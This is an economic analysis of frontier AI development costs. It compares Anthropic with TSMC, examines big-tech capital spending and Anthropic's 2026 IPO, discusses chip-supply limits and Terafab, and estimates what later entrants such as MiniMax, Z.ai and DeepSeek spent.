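In 2025 Meta tried to hire rivals' best researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million, and OpenAI later announced bonuses of $1.5 million to persuade people to stay. Altman's figure is a rival's claim about the largest offers, so it is a poor basis for estimating average pay. But $100 million is less than half the $225 million price calculated earlier for a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, so a developer could rationally pay that much for someone whose judgement made a few such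 runs succeed.

### Capital per worker

To compare capital intensity, a forecaster can divide each company's capital by its number of employees. TSMC had NT$4,116 billion of non-current assets at the end of 2025. These are mainly its plants and machines, at their value after depreciation, with some financial assets. At about NT$32 to the dollar, that is roughly $130 billion:

$$\frac{\$130\text{ billion}}{90{,}000} \approx \$1.4\text{ million per employee}$$

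Anthropic's $18.8 billion compute bill for the first nine months of 2026 gives, at a yearly rate:

$$\frac{\$18.8\text{ billion}}{5{,}300} \times \frac{12}{9} \approx \$4.7\text{ million per employee}$$

Anthropic's figure covers a single year, so it is better compared with TSMC's 2026 capital budget than with TSMC's assets. That budget is about $700,000 per employee, so Anthropic spends roughly seven times as much per person on compute as TSMC does on plants and equipment.

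Anthropic rents most of its compute, so counting only the machines it owns would give a very different answer. This rough estimate therefore covers the data centres it uses, whether owned or rented. At Epoch AI's $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, Anthropic's spending would pay for about 3 gigawatts. Data centres of that size would cost $103 billion to $139 billion to build at the Bernstein and Foxconn prices, or $19 million to $26 million per Anthropic employee. If the suppliers charged twice their own costs, the range would fall to $10 million to $13 million, still at least seven times TSMC's figure.

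Renting also keeps the people who run the data centres off Anthropic's payroll. But even if its suppliers employed another 5,300 people on its behalf, compute spending would be $2.4 million per worker, more than three times TSMC's capital budget per employee. AI development is more capital-intensive per person, although renting compute affects the size of the gap.

The two companies are similar, however, in how much they spend on staff relative to capital or compute. TSMC's payroll is about $12 billion a year, compared with $40 billion to $41 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, so staff account for about 23 per cent of the two combined. Anthropic spent $4.86 billion on staff in nine months, or 21 per cent of its combined spending on staff and compute. Anthropic's capital per worker is high partly because it employs a few very highly paid people, while TSMC employs many at ordinary professional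 salaries.

The staff share could be higher for research alone. Anthropic's personnel cost was about $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026. If every employee had worked on research, staff would have made up about 35 per cent of the combined cost of staff and research compute, using the lower earlier estimate of $5.93 billion for research compute and internal use. The true share must be smaller, because many employees sell or support products. The staff share was 29 to 49 per cent for the older models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so compute's share has probably grown.

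### How much research each advance takes

Chipmaking offers the best long record of how much research it takes to sustain a steady rate of progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb examined Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They defined research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate of chip density}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

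Chip density grew at a steady 35 per cent a year, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Doubling the density therefore took about 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the beginning. The effort needed doubled about every ten years (calculated).

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. The result is a number of "effective" workers, meaning how many the money could have hired, though some of it bought equipment. Applying the same method to Anthropic's spending on staff and compute in the first nine months of 2026, with its own cost per employee as the wage, would give about 26,000 effective workers, almost five times its headcount. A forecaster therefore can't compare an 18-fold rise in this measure with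 a rise in the number of employees.

The measure also counts research that wasn't aimed at density, such as work on lowering power use and improving memory. If the share spent on other goals grew over time, the 18-fold figure is too high. The result also depends on how output is measured. A doubling now adds billions of transistors to a chip, compared with a few thousand in 1971, so each researcher adds far more transistors today. Bloom and colleagues used percentage growth because that is what theories of economic growth try to explain. The chip industry also describes its own progress this way.

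The writer Alexey Guzey has criticised the paper for treating total factor productivity, the part of economic output that capital and labour don't account for, as a measure of innovation. That objection applies to the paper's results for the whole economy but not to the chip case, where the output is a physical quantity. The evidence that each doubling became harder is strong, though the exact multiple depends on how one counts effort.

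A constant research staff would not have kept Moore's law going. If the same is true of AI research, a forecast that holds today's staff and compute fixed will overestimate progress. But 43 years of chipmaking can't show how fast the effort in AI must grow.

### Can compute replace researchers?

Whether an AI programme needs more people also depends on how easily it can use compute instead. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, written $\sigma$. It measures how strongly companies change their mix of two inputs when relative prices change:

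$$\sigma = \frac{\text{percentage change in compute per researcher}}{\text{percentage change in wages relative to the price of compute}}$$

If $\sigma$ is 2 and wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about 2 per cent more compute per researcher. If $\sigma$ is zero, it will use the same amount of compute per researcher whatever the prices.

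The value matters most when one input grows much faster than the other. Take a programme in which compute and research labour start with equal weight, and increase only the labour. The output in the table comes from the standard formula with a constant elasticity, and the starting output is 1:

| Research labour | Output if $\sigma = 0.5$ | Output if $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
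| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30.3 |

With a fixed stock of chips, extra labour can raise output only up to a ceiling if $\sigma$ is below 1 (the inputs are complements), but can keep raising it if $\sigma$ is above 1 (they are substitutes). This matters for AI systems that do research, because many copies of a capable system would provide a lot of labour but might have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

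In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate $\sigma$ from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They compared changes in each company's research compute per worker with changes in wages relative to the price of compute. In their baseline specification, $\sigma$ was about 2.6, which makes compute and researchers good substitutes.

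Their other specification replaced the total amount of compute with the number of experiments that compute could run at the scale of the largest models. As those models grew, each such experiment became more expensive, even though the price of a unit of compute fell. The companies did not run far fewer of these experiments per researcher in response. The estimate of $\sigma$ was therefore about −0.1, which is effectively zero because $\sigma$ can't be negative for a company that minimises its costs. Under this specification, the two inputs are strong complements.

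The same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Tom Davidson (2025) points out in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that models have grown so quickly that researchers can run fewer full-scale experiments, yet algorithms have continued to improve. This is a good reason to doubt that full-scale experiments are essential, but it is not conclusive, because the number of researchers was growing at the same time and may have made up for the lack of large experiments.

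The data also provide few observations, since they cover only four companies over a decade. Wages, compute and headcount all rose together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of prices from a general trend. The disagreement over OpenAI's headcount adds to the problem because the two sets of counts diverge only after 2023, so the choice between them changes the trend. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect the estimated response to prices.

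According to Anthropic's accounts, its compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.8 times as large as a year earlier, and its staff was 2.7 times as large. Spending on compute per employee therefore rose by almost 80 per cent. But part of the increase came from higher prices and part from serving more customers, so it is not evidence that chips were replacing researchers.

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is strong enough to be the only basis for a forecast. An estimate of the resources for general-purpose AI should show results for one value of $\sigma$ well below 1 and one well above 1.

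### AI systems as research labour

Headcount has become a worse measure of research labour because AI systems now do part of the work. According to Anthropic's filing, described in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026), Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Claude also runs experiments, prepares training data and automates evaluations, while engineers spend more of their time directing and reviewing its work.

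None of this makes an engineer 45 times as productive. Code is an intermediate product, and a model can write a lot of it without improving the result. If researchers have to wait for compute or code review, most of the extra code will not speed up research.

Anthropic has also valued its own use of Claude at the rates it charges customers. Since April 2026, that value has exceeded the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding share awards. It rose more than 250-fold between January and September, which would mean doubling every month at a steady rate.

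Personnel costs without share awards were about $200 million a month in the third quarter. If internal use was worth roughly that much in April and then doubled every month, it would have reached more than $6 billion a month by September, which is implausible because Anthropic's whole compute bill averaged only $3.3 billion a month that quarter. Either most of the growth came before April, or the list price is well above what the compute costs Anthropic. The figure is good evidence that use grew enormously, but it can't be converted into a number of equivalent employees.

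In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure of who does the research. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. A model that misjudges a task's difficulty or a person's contribution could distort the result, and using the same kind of model every month would not remove the error. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it a reason to prefer a high number. People outside Anthropic would need to rate a sample of the same work before a forecaster could treat the 26 per cent as a measurement of labour.

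Even a perfect measure would not show that Anthropic could do without 26 per cent of its researchers, because Claude might have led work that nobody would otherwise have done, and people still spend time supervising it. Anthropic's headcount was still growing 2.7-fold a year while Claude took on this work.

A cost estimate should record AI labour as compute. The chips that run Claude for Anthropic's engineers are already in the compute bill, so adding the list price of that use to the payroll would count the same labour twice. A forecaster who needs a headcount should give separate figures for the number of people, their cost including share awards, and the compute they use for AI assistance.

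## How far company budgets and chip supply can stretch

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta plan to spend a total of $720 billion to $740 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That is eleven or twelve times TSMC's capital budget for the year. Amazon's share, about $220 billion, would buy nearly eight 2-nanometre plants at IBS's price. These companies can clearly afford a project that costs as much as a leading chip factory. How much more they could spend is less clear, because most of them already spend more cash than their operations bring in.

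### What the four largest investors spend

The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 (calculated from Fitzgerald's figures), and the Financial Times counted $410 billion for 2025. Their plans for 2026 are 76 to 80 per cent above the 2025 total. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*.

Free cash flow, in the last column of the table, is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment.

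| Company | Capital expenditure, July to September 2026 | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over twelve months |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion in the quarter |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion | negative in the quarter |
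| All four | about $210 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion | $62.4 billion over twelve months |

The 2026 column contains plans, and the other two contain reported results or Fitzgerald's totals of them. Microsoft's $170 billion could cover either the calendar year or its financial year, which starts in July. The calendar year is more likely, because Microsoft already spends $45.2 billion a quarter and would have to cut back to spend only $170 billion in the financial year ending next June.

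The Straits Times' *Amazon slides on light Q4 sales estimates, high cash burn* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Alphabet's finance chief expects a significant increase and will give details with the fourth-quarter results, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely. Bank of America's estimate for the large cloud companies goes up to $1.163 trillion, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), from the Italian news site LaC News24. That would be about 1 per cent of world output.

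Research budgets are less useful for this comparison, because they cover work on every product a company sells.

Most, but not all, of the capital spending serves AI. Alphabet says the vast majority of its third-quarter spending went on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments. About 65 per cent of that infrastructure money went on servers and network equipment, and the rest on data centres. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending, or about 65 per cent (calculated from Fitzgerald's figures). Amazon's total includes robots and satellites, and not all of AWS's computing is for AI.

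A rough calculation suggests that capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers, accounts for roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the nearly $1 trillion that the world is spending on AI this year. Epoch AI cites forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier, and Anthropic had 1.4 according to an internal OpenAI memo. Together they would add 6.7 to 8.7 gigawatts, which would cost $235 billion to $409 billion at the Bernstein and Foxconn prices of $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. The timing is approximate because the builders paid for part of that capacity in 2025 and are already paying for sites that will open in 2027.

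### Where the money comes from

Older businesses have paid for most of the construction so far. In 2025, Amazon's operations generated $139.5 billion in cash, which covered its purchases of property and equipment with $11.2 billion left over. In the twelve months to September 2026, operating cash rose to $168.3 billion, but Amazon spent about $211 billion on property and equipment (calculated from its free cash flow; Amazon, 2026). The four companies' combined free cash flow fell by 70 per cent in a year.

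Alphabet has more room to spend. Its operations produced $42.3 billion in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), but it spent $9.1 billion more than it took in. Without a $5.2 billion payment towards a European fine, the gap would have been about $4 billion. Alphabet held $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, enough to cover a gap of $9.1 billion a quarter for seven years. If the gap kept growing, the money would run out much sooner.

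The cash also depends on businesses that AI may weaken. Alphabet admits it earns less from searches in AI Mode, its chatbot-like version of Google, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Sales at Amazon's online stores grew only 2 per cent in the quarter, partly because the company had moved Prime Day to an earlier quarter.

Companies are borrowing to cover part of the gap. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, in the first nine months of 2026. It also reports that Goldman Sachs forecasts another $400 billion in 2027. Interest on $400 billion would be $23 billion a year at 5.75 per cent, the rate on most of the debt for Anthropic's TPU systems. That is a seventh of the cash that Amazon's operations alone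 generate each year.

Lenders' confidence, rather than interest, therefore limits how much companies this profitable can borrow. Lenders have to believe that the chips will earn back their cost before they become obsolete, and each new loan adds to what they could lose if demand is weaker than expected. Amazon is still some way from that limit. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)* puts its net debt at $157.7 billion including leases, slightly less than a year of operating cash flow.

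Some borrowing happens outside the large companies. Meta will own 20 per cent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion together, and it will pay rent from 2028 and 2029. If Meta contributes $8.2 billion, other investors must provide nearly $33 billion, which will never appear in Meta's capital expenditure. By the end of September, Alphabet had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, a little more than Anthropic's total commitments. Part of that may well pay for computers that Anthropic has agreed to rent, so adding the two totals could count some spending twice.

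### What Anthropic's listing raised

A company can also raise money by selling shares. Alphabet raised $12.4 billion this way in the third quarter, much less than Anthropic raised in November.

Anthropic's shares started trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, passing the $75 billion record that SpaceX set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic should receive about $79.4 billion of this, because its co-founders sold some of the shares. The banks that ran the sale can buy more shares, which could bring the total to $93.5 billion, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

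The sale brings Anthropic's funds to about $211 billion, including the cash and short-term investments it held in September. That is three times the $70.7 billion of compute and other commitments due in the year to September 2027, before counting any revenue. Anthropic sold only about 5 per cent of the company, because investors valued the whole at $1.5 trillion. A developer valued at $50 billion could not raise as much by selling all its shares.

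Orders came to nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, so investors were evidently willing to put in more at that price. But demand can change quickly, and a company that has to sell shares after their price falls must give up a much larger stake to pay for the same compute.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

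Part of Anthropic's money came from companies that sell to it. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC were among the investors that agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a private placement, a sale to chosen buyers. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* adds the $26 billion to the public offering, for a total of more than $107 billion. Asianet Newsable counts the $26 billion as part of the $81.3 billion. The $79.4 billion is the safer figure until the accounts show which is correct.

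Under this arrangement, a supplier buys shares in a developer, the developer spends the money on compute, and some of it returns to the supplier as sales. The $26 billion could cover 37 per cent of what Anthropic must pay in the year to September 2027, but it is only 4 per cent of the total for the seven large contracts with stated prices. Customers or other investors will have to pay for nearly all of the rest.

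Such investments can also raise the supplier's reported profits. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. The rising value of Anthropic, which is also a customer, accounted for most of Amazon's profit that quarter. Paper gains don't provide cash for construction, and they can reverse. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its share investments in the third quarter, partly because of SpaceX. If a developer ran into trouble, its suppliers would lose sales while their shares in it lost value.

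### Is the spending a bubble?

People who call the spending a bubble argue that it has grown beyond any revenue that could repay it. Free cash flow is falling and debt is rising, while growth in advertising and online shopping is slowing. Investors showed the same concern in October, when, The Business Times reports, Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in a day although its cloud sales had more than doubled. Meta told investors that Muse, its new AI assistant, takes a great deal of compute to run and would become profitable only after large gains in efficiency.

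The opposing case is based on the cloud businesses' results. In the third quarter, revenue grew 39 per cent to $46.0 billion at AWS, 103 per cent to $30.7 billion at Google Cloud, and 48 per cent to $33.2 billion at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. AWS and Google Cloud earned operating profits of well over a third of their revenue. Hargreaves Lansdown says that demand for AWS still exceeds its capacity and that its orders come from a wide mix of customers, not just a few AI developers. Anthropic's spending supports the point about customers, because its whole compute bill for the quarter was $9.9 billion, equal to 9 per cent of the three clouds' combined revenue, and some of that money went to other suppliers.

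A forecaster can test the two cases by comparing the growth in revenue with the yearly cost of the new assets. The three clouds' combined revenue was about $39 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion at an annual rate. Their parent companies plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026. Using Alphabet's split between equipment and buildings and the recovery factors in Epoch AI's data centre model, the annualised capital cost in billions of dollars is:

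$$590 \times (0.65 \times 0.24 + 0.35 \times 0.13) \approx 119$$

The extra revenue covers the extra capital cost and leaves a modest $38 billion for electricity, staff and all other costs. Some of the revenue is unrelated to AI, and Google's includes one-off sales of its TPU systems. On the other hand, the calculation counts Amazon's warehouses and the chips behind Google's own products as cloud costs, and many of the assets bought in 2026 are not yet earning revenue.

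Customer spending therefore seems to cover roughly the present rate of construction, but it does not yet cover $1 trillion a year. Amazon forecasts AWS growth of more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and if the other clouds grow as fast, revenue could cover a higher budget. Today's revenue is real, but if growth slows before the new sites fill up, the companies will have bought too much capacity.

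### Frontier developers' share of the world's compute

Money only helps a developer if there are chips to buy or rent. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The five were OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier AI division.

Chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then, but companies need time to install them, so 12 million to 16 million were probably running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had fewer than 4 million, or 20 to 30 per cent of the total. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI chips but may have used only half for frontier models, which adds roughly 15 percentage points. Cloud companies that run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers may account for another 5 points.

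Those estimates add up to between 40 and 50 per cent, so the total could be only slightly "less than half". Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. The rest of the compute probably went to smaller language-model developers, to recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, and to AI for images, biology and robots.

A developer can thus grow faster than the world's supply for a while by taking over chips that others use now. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading developers that start with 20 per cent of the world's compute. Their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock triples, so their share is multiplied by 4/3 each year. After $t$ years it is

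$$s(t) = 0.20 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^t$$

The share doubles when $(4/3)^t = 2$, which takes $\ln 2 / \ln(4/3) \approx 2.4$ years. It reaches 80 per cent after 4.8 years and would pass 100 per cent after 5.6, so the growth has to slow before then. The answer depends heavily on the growth of the world's stock:

| Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share doubles after | Share reaches 100% after |
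|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.5-fold | 5.2 years | 12.1 years |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 2.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |

Only the middle row is Epoch AI's example. The bottom row is also plausible, because Epoch AI expects spending growth of about 70 per cent a year to raise computing capacity two- to threefold.

Once the leading developers use nearly all the compute, they can keep increasing their share of it fourfold a year only if the total supply grows that fast. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49 per cent a year, so spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029, more than 6 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically. Slower growth in compute would not stop progress, since even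 a flat budget buys more and better chips every year.

### Why larger projects take longer

Another reason to expect slower growth is the time that large projects take. Epoch AI estimated, when OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute, that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year of lead time, the delay between planning a project and putting the resulting model into use. Each increase in scale brings a slower kind of work:

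| What the developer needs | Value of its compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Major upgrades to chip factories | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

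The $300 billion in the last row is the spending on compute at which existing chip factories can no longer make enough chips, not the price of a factory.

The argument also depends on the assumption that investors prefer to pay for a tenfold increase in compute, see what the resulting model earns, and then decide on the next increase, because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase would earn. Longer lead times delay each decision. OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have reached $1 trillion in about 2030, but with the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it to get there around 2035.

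The general direction of the effect is convincing, but its estimated size is not. In its discussion of uncertainties, Epoch AI uses eight months for each tenfold increase as its central figure, rather than a year, and treats four months as plausible. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes up to two years. Developers have also stopped waiting for results. Anthropic has signed contracts that run into the 2030s, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. However, Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late.

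Chip factories set the slowest pace. SEMI, the industry body, projects that capacity for the most advanced chips, those of the 7-nanometre generation and newer, will grow by about 14 per cent a year. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025. Better chips explain part of the difference, and chipmakers must have given AI a larger share of their capacity as well. If chip performance per wafer rises as fast as performance per dollar, AI's share would have to grow by

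$$\frac{3}{1.14 \times 1.49} \approx 1.8$$

times a year for compute to keep tripling. Nvidia had about 20 per cent of TSMC's capacity by the outside estimate given earlier. A share of that size would reach 100 per cent in less than three years. Performance per dollar is a poor substitute for performance per wafer, so the date is very rough. Still, AI developers can outbid phone and computer makers for capacity only until there is none left to take.

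### Musk's Terafab

An AI company that can't get enough chips could try to make its own. Elon Musk announced such a project, called Terafab, to supply Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*, the plan starts with an investment of about $20 billion. A single site would make processors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and package them together. The eventual target is to make enough chips each year to draw one terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power.

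The only amount in the announced plan is $20 billion, which is less than IBS's price for one 2-nanometre plant. The $5 trillion figure in many discussions of Terafab is Bernstein's estimate of what the one-terawatt target would cost. Bernstein worked backwards from that power target to the number of server cabinets, then to chips and wafers, and concluded that Terafab would need 142 to 358 factories.

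Bernstein assumes each factory costs $35 billion, so 142 factories would cost just under $5 trillion and 358 would cost $12.5 trillion. Its headline figure is the low end of that range. Tom's Hardware disputes Bernstein's assumptions and estimates well over $4 trillion. It points out that a modern leading factory, or one phase of a larger site, usually starts about 20,000 wafers a month, not the 50,000 Bernstein assumed. The processors alone would require 25.1 million wafers a year, while TSMC shipped 15 million wafers of all kinds in 2025.

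The supply of chipmaking tools would run out before the money did. Tom's Hardware estimates that the processor factories would need 12,600 lithography machines. ASML shipped 179 of the relevant types in 2025, so equipping the factories at that rate would take about 70 years. Tom's Hardware also doubts that a newcomer could develop a leading process in less than five years, and expects no chips from Terafab's own process before the 2030s. Even a company that licenses a transistor design has to learn for itself how to combine hundreds of manufacturing steps with a good yield.

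A smaller Terafab, built to supply only one developer, would need one or two leading factories rather than hundreds. At Bernstein's conversion rate of 25.1 million processor wafers per 1,000 gigawatts, a factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month could supply almost 10 gigawatts a year, or about 7.6 with a yield of 80 per cent. The lower figure is four times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware prices such a plant at about $30 billion. The developer would still need memory, packaging and a working manufacturing process. Experience running such factories is scarcer, and $20 billion does not buy it.

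### Could AI speed up chip production?

A chip factory spends much of its time waiting for physical processes. This is a reason to doubt that very capable AI will remove these limits by designing better factories and running them itself, as some people expect. An AI that could do all office work at ten times human speed could plan construction and trace defects much faster than engineers do now, but concrete would still need about a month to reach full strength, and a batch of wafers can take months to pass through a plant.

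Simulation cannot yet replace those batches. The steps in making a chip affect one another, so a small change early on may cause a defect hundreds of steps later. Engineers find many such problems only by running large numbers of real wafers. ASML faces similar delays because its suppliers need time to expand and its machines take months to assemble and test. Robots would add little inside the plant, where machines already handle the wafers and people mainly do repairs.

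A rough guess from inside the industry is that AI of this kind would raise the growth rate of chip production by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three years. For the most advanced chips, annual growth would rise from SEMI's figure of 14 per cent to between 17 and 18 per cent. After three years, world capacity for making these chips would be 8 to 11 per cent higher than otherwise (calculated). The guess depends on processes that nobody has tried to speed up with such AI, and it would be far too low if there were a breakthrough in simulating defects.

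The strongest reply is that these limits are real but don't matter much, because AI can improve without more factories. Researchers, or AI systems, can find algorithms that do more with each chip. Chip designers can get more performance from the same number of wafers, and AI developers can take over capacity that now serves other customers. All of these can happen faster than building a plant. The reply is weaker if finding better algorithms requires experiments on the scale of the largest models, which is the unsettled question behind Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates.

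## What later entrants paid

A frontier model may cost a later entrant less than it cost OpenAI or Anthropic, because a follower can skip some of the exploration. Forecasts based on those two companies' spending may therefore be too high. Two Chinese developers have published accounts that help show how much a follower saves. Chipmaking offers a second test, because Intel and Japan's Rapidus are spending billions of dollars to catch up with TSMC.

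### The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and disclosed in their prospectuses how much they had spent on research compute. Both companies also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of the final training runs and compare it with the total.

Neither prospectus covered all of 2025, so Denain and Wu matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. They matched Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released between October 2024 and September 2025. They then ran their cost formula 50,000 times, varying the chip price, utilisation and, where a developer had disclosed too little, the number of operations.

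| Developer | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

The two Chinese companies reported their research compute. OpenAI's total and all three shares are outside estimates, and the last two columns are calculated.

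In theory, a follower should spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs than a company at the frontier does. A company at the frontier has many plausible ideas and has to test them at scale to find out which ones work. A follower can read the leaders' papers, train on their models' answers, or study a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because the follower can stop testing the alternatives.

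MiniMax fits this theory, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost about $18 million, with a 90 per cent range of $5 million to $51 million. At the top of that range, that run alone would have taken 36 per cent of MiniMax's research compute. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. That figure is too low, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo research.

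Z.ai's share may be too high because its $216 million total covers fees to outside suppliers but not the hardware it owns. A larger total would bring the share even closer to OpenAI's. The study puts utilisation during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by practising, at 5 to 20 per cent in the main text but 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The lower range would make post-training more expensive and raise the estimated shares.

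Data from these three companies can't settle the question. Only one is a leader, its figures are for an earlier period, and the two followers differ from each other more than Z.ai differs from OpenAI. The companies' business models and their distance from the frontier could explain the differences equally well.

The other result, which is firmer, is that both followers spent more than three-quarters of their research compute on work other than final training runs, on the central estimates. Exploration is therefore an expense for followers too, since a company that already knows roughly what works still has to make it work on its own data and chips.

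### Where the saving came from

OpenAI's research compute cost 35 times as much as MiniMax's and 23 times as much as Z.ai's. A forecaster can split that ratio into two parts:

$$\frac{R_L}{R_F} = \frac{T_L}{T_F} \times \frac{s_F}{s_L}$$

$R$ is research compute, $T$ is the cost of final runs, and $s$ is final runs' share of research compute. $L$ is the leader and $F$ is the follower. The ratio of 35 for MiniMax is roughly 15 times 2.4, and the ratio of 23 for Z.ai is roughly 18 times 1.3 (calculated from Denain and Wu's figures).

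Cheaper final runs account for much more of the gap than reduced exploration does. If MiniMax had divided its money as OpenAI did, spending $32 million on final runs would have meant spending about $332 million on research compute. It actually spent $141 million, a saving of 58 per cent. The same calculation gives Z.ai a saving of 22 per cent.

However, the split doesn't show how much followers save by copying. A follower's final run may be cheap because the model is smaller and weaker, or because the follower learned a method from the leaders that needs fewer operations, and we can't tell which from the accounts.

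The gap was also large in 2025, when Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, according to a press report relayed by Epoch AI. That was 19 to 29 times what the two followers spent on research compute. But the followers' costs are growing too, and they have to keep spending to stay within a few months of the leaders. MiniMax began preparing a second listing, in Shanghai, six months after its first, and Caixin Global (2026) linked the move to soaring computing costs and persistent losses among China's leading developers.

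### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known claim about a later entrant's costs is DeepSeek's statement in December 2024 that training its V3 model cost $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) bases this figure on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips.

The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 is a reported number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed price. It excludes salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes the cost of two other DeepSeek models, V2 and R1. DeepSeek had already tested the two main features of V3's architecture in V2, its previous model. It also trained V3 on reasoning produced by its R1 models, which helps to explain why post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours,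 or $10,000.

The number of hours DeepSeek reported is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to predict about 2.5 million hours for a model of V3's size. It predicted a lower cost, $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper compute. The predicted $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations would fit into DeepSeek's reported hours at 19 to 29 per cent utilisation, depending on arithmetic precision, which is well within the normal range for pre-training (calculated).

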